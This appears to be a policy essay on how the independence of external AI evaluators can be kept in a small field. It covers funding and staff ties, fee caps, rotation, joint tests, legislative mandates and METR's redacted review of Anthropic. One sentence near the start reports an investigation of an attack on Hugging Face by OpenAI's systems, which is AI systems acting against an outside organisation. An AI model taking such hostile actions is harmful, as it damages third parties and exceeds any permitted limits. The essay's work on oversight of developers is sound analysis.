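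People also move between developers and evaluators. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that an Anthropic employee left to join METR. A lead outside investigator of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR said Christiano joined after the investigation ended.

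Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the problem goes beyond individual cases because billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. Bak-Coleman asks whether the public would trust a group called "Cleaner Futures" to inspect oil companies if its money came from a charity with similar ties to them. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to developers' employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR.

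AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small, and that former employees of developers are well suited to testing the developers' models. This explains the ties but doesn't make them harmless. However, neither Bak-Coleman nor Gyges shows that the ties changed a result, and METR has published criticism of Anthropic's risk reports. A donor with shares in a developer also has less direct control over an evaluator than a customer who can cancel a contract.

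### How many clients a fee cap requires

Accountants treat it as a warning sign when a firm gets more than 15% of its income from one listed client. An evaluator whose only income is equal fees from its clients would need at least seven clients to stay below that level, because six would each provide 16.7% of its income and seven would each provide 14.3%.

The best-known Western developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Mistral and xAI. An evaluator that tested only frontier models would need equal fees from nearly all of them. If four evaluators each worked for seven of these eight developers, they would have 28 contracts, and every developer would need three or four evaluators. Each evaluator would spend much of its time learning how different companies work.

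An evaluator with fewer clients can comply if it has other income. If three developers each provide 15% of its income, the other 55% must come from elsewhere, such as grants or tests for hospitals and banks. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions typically set the limit at 10% or 15%, and suggest that frontier AI may need a higher one.

A cap can also miss an evaluator's dependence on a developer. METR passes any limit on fees because it charges none, yet it cannot do its deepest work without developers' permission. A large consulting firm with $10 billion of income would easily pass if it received $200 million, or 2% of the total, from one developer, even if the unit that does the testing earned 80% of its income from that developer. The cap should apply to the unit as well as the firm.

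### Rotation, assignment and joint tests in a small field

A developer that uses one evaluator at a time needs at least

1 + (waiting period ÷ length of contract, rounded up)

evaluators for rotation to work. With a three-year contract and a three-year wait before returning, two are enough. With a four-year wait, which the EU requires of financial auditors, the developer needs a third because the first cannot return in time.

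When only two evaluators exist, rotation just swaps them, so each will examine the other's work. That should encourage care, but they may also come to judge each other leniently, because each knows the other will soon review its work.

Random assignment is useful even with only two evaluators if one is lenient, since a developer with a free choice would pick that one every time. If each evaluator is equally likely to be assigned, the chance of getting the lenient one for four models in a row is only 1 in 16. However, if either evaluator has a conflict of interest, only the other can be assigned.

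If there are only two evaluators and they run a test together, nobody is left to repeat the work or take over later. With three, the developer could use two at a time and replace one at the end of each term. That works only if the third is available throughout and the required wait before a replaced evaluator can return is no longer than one term.

Combining rules uses up evaluators even faster. Suppose OpenAI wanted an outsider to certify the anti-scheming training that it developed with Apollo. The table lists six private evaluators of autonomy and misalignment:

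1. Apollo cannot take the job because it would be judging its own work.
2. A strict ban on advisory work would probably exclude Goodfire, whose findings are meant to help OpenAI improve its models.
3. A rule against economic ties to competitors, like the one for the EU's notified bodies, would probably exclude Faculty because of Accenture's partnership with Anthropic.
4. METR, Transluce and Redwood remain. If one of them did the previous test, rotation removes it, and a joint test uses the other two.

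Even those two might not be entirely separate. Bak-Coleman points out that a METR board member was once a founding adviser to Transluce.

Limits on individuals further reduce the number of eligible evaluators. Suppose a field has 40 qualified people. Of these, 12 own shares in the developer, 10 left its staff within the past year, and five are in both groups. Excluding everyone in either group leaves 40 − 12 − 10 + 5 = 23 people. Some of the 12 shareholders may be unable to sell their shares quickly, because many frontier developers are private companies.

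### Adapting the rules to a small pool

Brundage and colleagues would reserve the strictest requirements for lead evaluators, who could not own shares in the developer directly and would have to disclose indirect holdings, such as those through an investment fund. Other team members could keep their shares if they disclosed them, so the 12 shareholders in the example of 40 people could still work on the team.

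They would also adapt cooling-off periods. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, people who recently left the developer could do narrowly defined technical work as subcontractors. Someone who left last month might explain how the developer's training records are organised, while a lead evaluator without ties to the developer decides which records to examine and writes the conclusion. The evaluator would have to justify and prominently disclose every departure from normal practice.

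A lead evaluator might become a front for a subcontractor who has a conflict of interest and does the real work. Brundage and colleagues accept this risk because it exists under any conflict-of-interest rule, and they suggest that leads sign their findings. A signature makes the lead accountable, but a record of who chose the tests and drafted each conclusion would be better evidence of who was in charge.

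Several small evaluators could also form a consortium, or work as subcontractors under a lead that takes responsibility for the whole audit. Either arrangement gives the team a wider range of skills but doesn't create more independent teams. If the only three evaluators in a field formed a consortium, no other evaluator would be left to check their result.

### When exceptions become permanent

The main objection to these adaptations is that a temporary exception can remove the pressure to end the shortage. An evaluator that is allowed to use people who recently worked for the developer has less reason to train others. Once its business depends on the developer's former staff, it will argue that the exception must continue. So will the developer, which benefits from being tested by former colleagues. They can then justify each renewal by citing a shortage that the exception helped to prolong.

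Some existing rules allow for this kind of shortage. Accountants may keep a large client beyond the normal limit if there is no viable alternative, and under the EU code, a developer that cannot find an evaluator can go without one. The EU also postponed its medical device deadlines when too few certifiers qualified in time.

Refusing every exception would probably mean no outside testing at all, so exceptions should be allowed, but with a fixed end date. Someone other than the evaluator or the developer should decide whether to extend them. A regulator could publish how many evaluators used each exception and how many new people those evaluators trained. If an exception expired before enough evaluators were available, government testers could do the testing.

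### Ways to enlarge the supply

Government testers would be the quickest addition in fields that involve state secrets. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits both with expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, lists security, independence from companies and access to classified information as advantages of having public bodies write tests. The drawbacks are that this is expensive and does not help other evaluators grow. Irwin (2026) also reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that many Americans who work on this issue expect bureaucracy and politics to slow a government programme.

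Central funding would let evaluators hire people before they have contracts. It would also address the payment problem, on which Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026. Anthropic's payments to Accenture suggest that developers are still some way from a general solution. But more funding cannot immediately increase the number of experienced testers, so if every evaluator receives more money at once, they will spend some of it outbidding one another for the same people.

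Universities could train new people, though this will take years. Kevin Frazier, who teaches some of the relevant skills at the University of Texas School of Law, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical and governance questions involved. Academics can help sooner by writing tests. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that some tests can be developed without access to the model being tested. A biology department could write questions about laboratory work, and a government institute could run them on an unreleased model. The institute would still have to check the questions, because Thurnherr and colleagues found that grants to outsiders make quality control harder.

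Large audit and security firms already have offices, legal departments and staff who know how to examine a company. Brundage and colleagues suggest pairing them with specialist evaluators. These partnerships may create new commercial ties. Accenture's main business includes helping companies adopt AI, so it has an interest in AI's success even if its evaluation fee doesn't depend on the findings. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many existing evaluations focus on performance and omit matters such as how often a model introduces software vulnerabilities. Booz Allen sells evaluations, but testing for these vulnerabilities is a useful example of what a security firm could add.

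Evaluators could also use their present staff more efficiently. Buck suspects that outsiders need to generate only a small share of the facts in a risk assessment and that the developer can report the rest. A small team could then review the developer's evidence and test a few important results itself. This makes sense only if the team can see the underlying records and choose which results to test without warning the developer, because otherwise it would be saving time by trusting the company it is supposed to check.

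### Whether a mandate would create evaluators

A legal requirement gives evaluators customers they can count on. People are more likely to train as evaluators, and investors to fund new evaluation firms, if developers cannot cancel all the work after a bad report. The planned spending by Anthropic and Accenture shows that expected demand can attract money even without a law, although a developer can end a voluntary programme whenever it loses interest.

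Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* says that financial auditing and other assurance professions developed over decades, often after crises. Waiting until AI evaluation is fully developed before requiring any tests could therefore take a very long time. The paper also warns that unclear liability discourages new evaluators, so a law that creates demand for evaluations might not bring in more evaluators if it leaves them exposed to unlimited claims. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company, told Fathom that being purely independent is "nearly impossible" because the field is still incomplete.

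An early mandate could increase demand for sign-offs faster than demand for good work. If an evaluator can carry out six careful tests a year and a new law leads developers to request ten, either four models wait or each test gets only 60% of the normal time. A developer with a launch date will prefer the shorter test, and an unskilled evaluator may offer one.

According to Irwin, the Mass Wins Act, a Massachusetts bill still before the legislature in mid-November, would require annual compliance audits and independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months. Five developers would need 15 of those evaluations a year. If each took as much work as Apollo's project at OpenAI, which took six people four months, or two person-years, the 15 evaluations would need 30 full-time experts. They would need 60 if two teams did each evaluation. Neither figure includes the annual audits.

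Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that designs standards for AI audits, called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask" but did not think it insurmountable. AVERI would gain influence if audits became compulsory. Still, 30 people is not an impossible number for companies that spend billions of dollars on AI. It would be harder to find 30 with the right skills and no serious conflicts of interest.

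Legislators can reduce the danger by announcing the requirement early and phasing it in as the number of evaluators grows. Illinois left almost 18 months between signing its law and the first required audits. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer told Irwin they were working on a federal bill with independent verifiers, and Jacobs said the government would do some of the work while the private field grew. That arrangement is better than an open-ended exemption because developers would still be tested during the shortage.

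### Which rules work with one evaluator

The table ranks the main rules by how many suitable evaluators each needs in a single field. A suitable evaluator has the right skills and no disqualifying conflict of interest.

| Rule | Minimum number | What can go wrong at the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Publication right | 1 | The developer may still remove evidence |
| Ban on contingent fees | 1 | The evaluator may still want future work |
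| Pooled funding | 1 | The evaluator still needs access |
| Ban on advisory work | 1 | One piece of advice can leave nobody to do the test |
| Liability | 1 | The only evaluator may refuse the risk |
| Accreditation | 1, plus an inspector | The regulator may hesitate to remove the only evaluator |
| Back-check | 2, one of which can be a government team | Both may use the same poor method |
| Random assignment | 2 | One conflict ends the draw |
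| Rotation | 2, or more if the wait exceeds the contract | The evaluators alternate |
| Joint test | 2, or 3 with rotation | Nobody remains to check or replace them |

The fee cap is missing because it depends mainly on the number of clients. Even if there were 20 evaluators, each would struggle to meet a 15% cap if they could sell only to the same three developers.

Legislators could start with the rules that need only one evaluator, add random assignment when a field has two, and require rotation and joint tests once it has at least three or four. They should count each field separately, since six evaluators of misalignment cannot replace a missing biology specialist.

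A sole evaluator can have a stronger bargaining position than one with competitors if the law requires an outside test and gives no exemption, because the developer cannot go to another evaluator or release its model without a test. If testing is voluntary, bargaining power shifts back to the developer, which can choose not to have its model tested.

The clearest recent example of a rule that works with one evaluator comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. But METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, and its contract let it disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether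 the findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Readers therefore learned how much was missing without needing a second evaluator. They still could not judge the missing evidence, which METR said often had several plausible interpretations. A government tester with access to the full text could provide a second interpretation while there are still too few private evaluators for joint tests.
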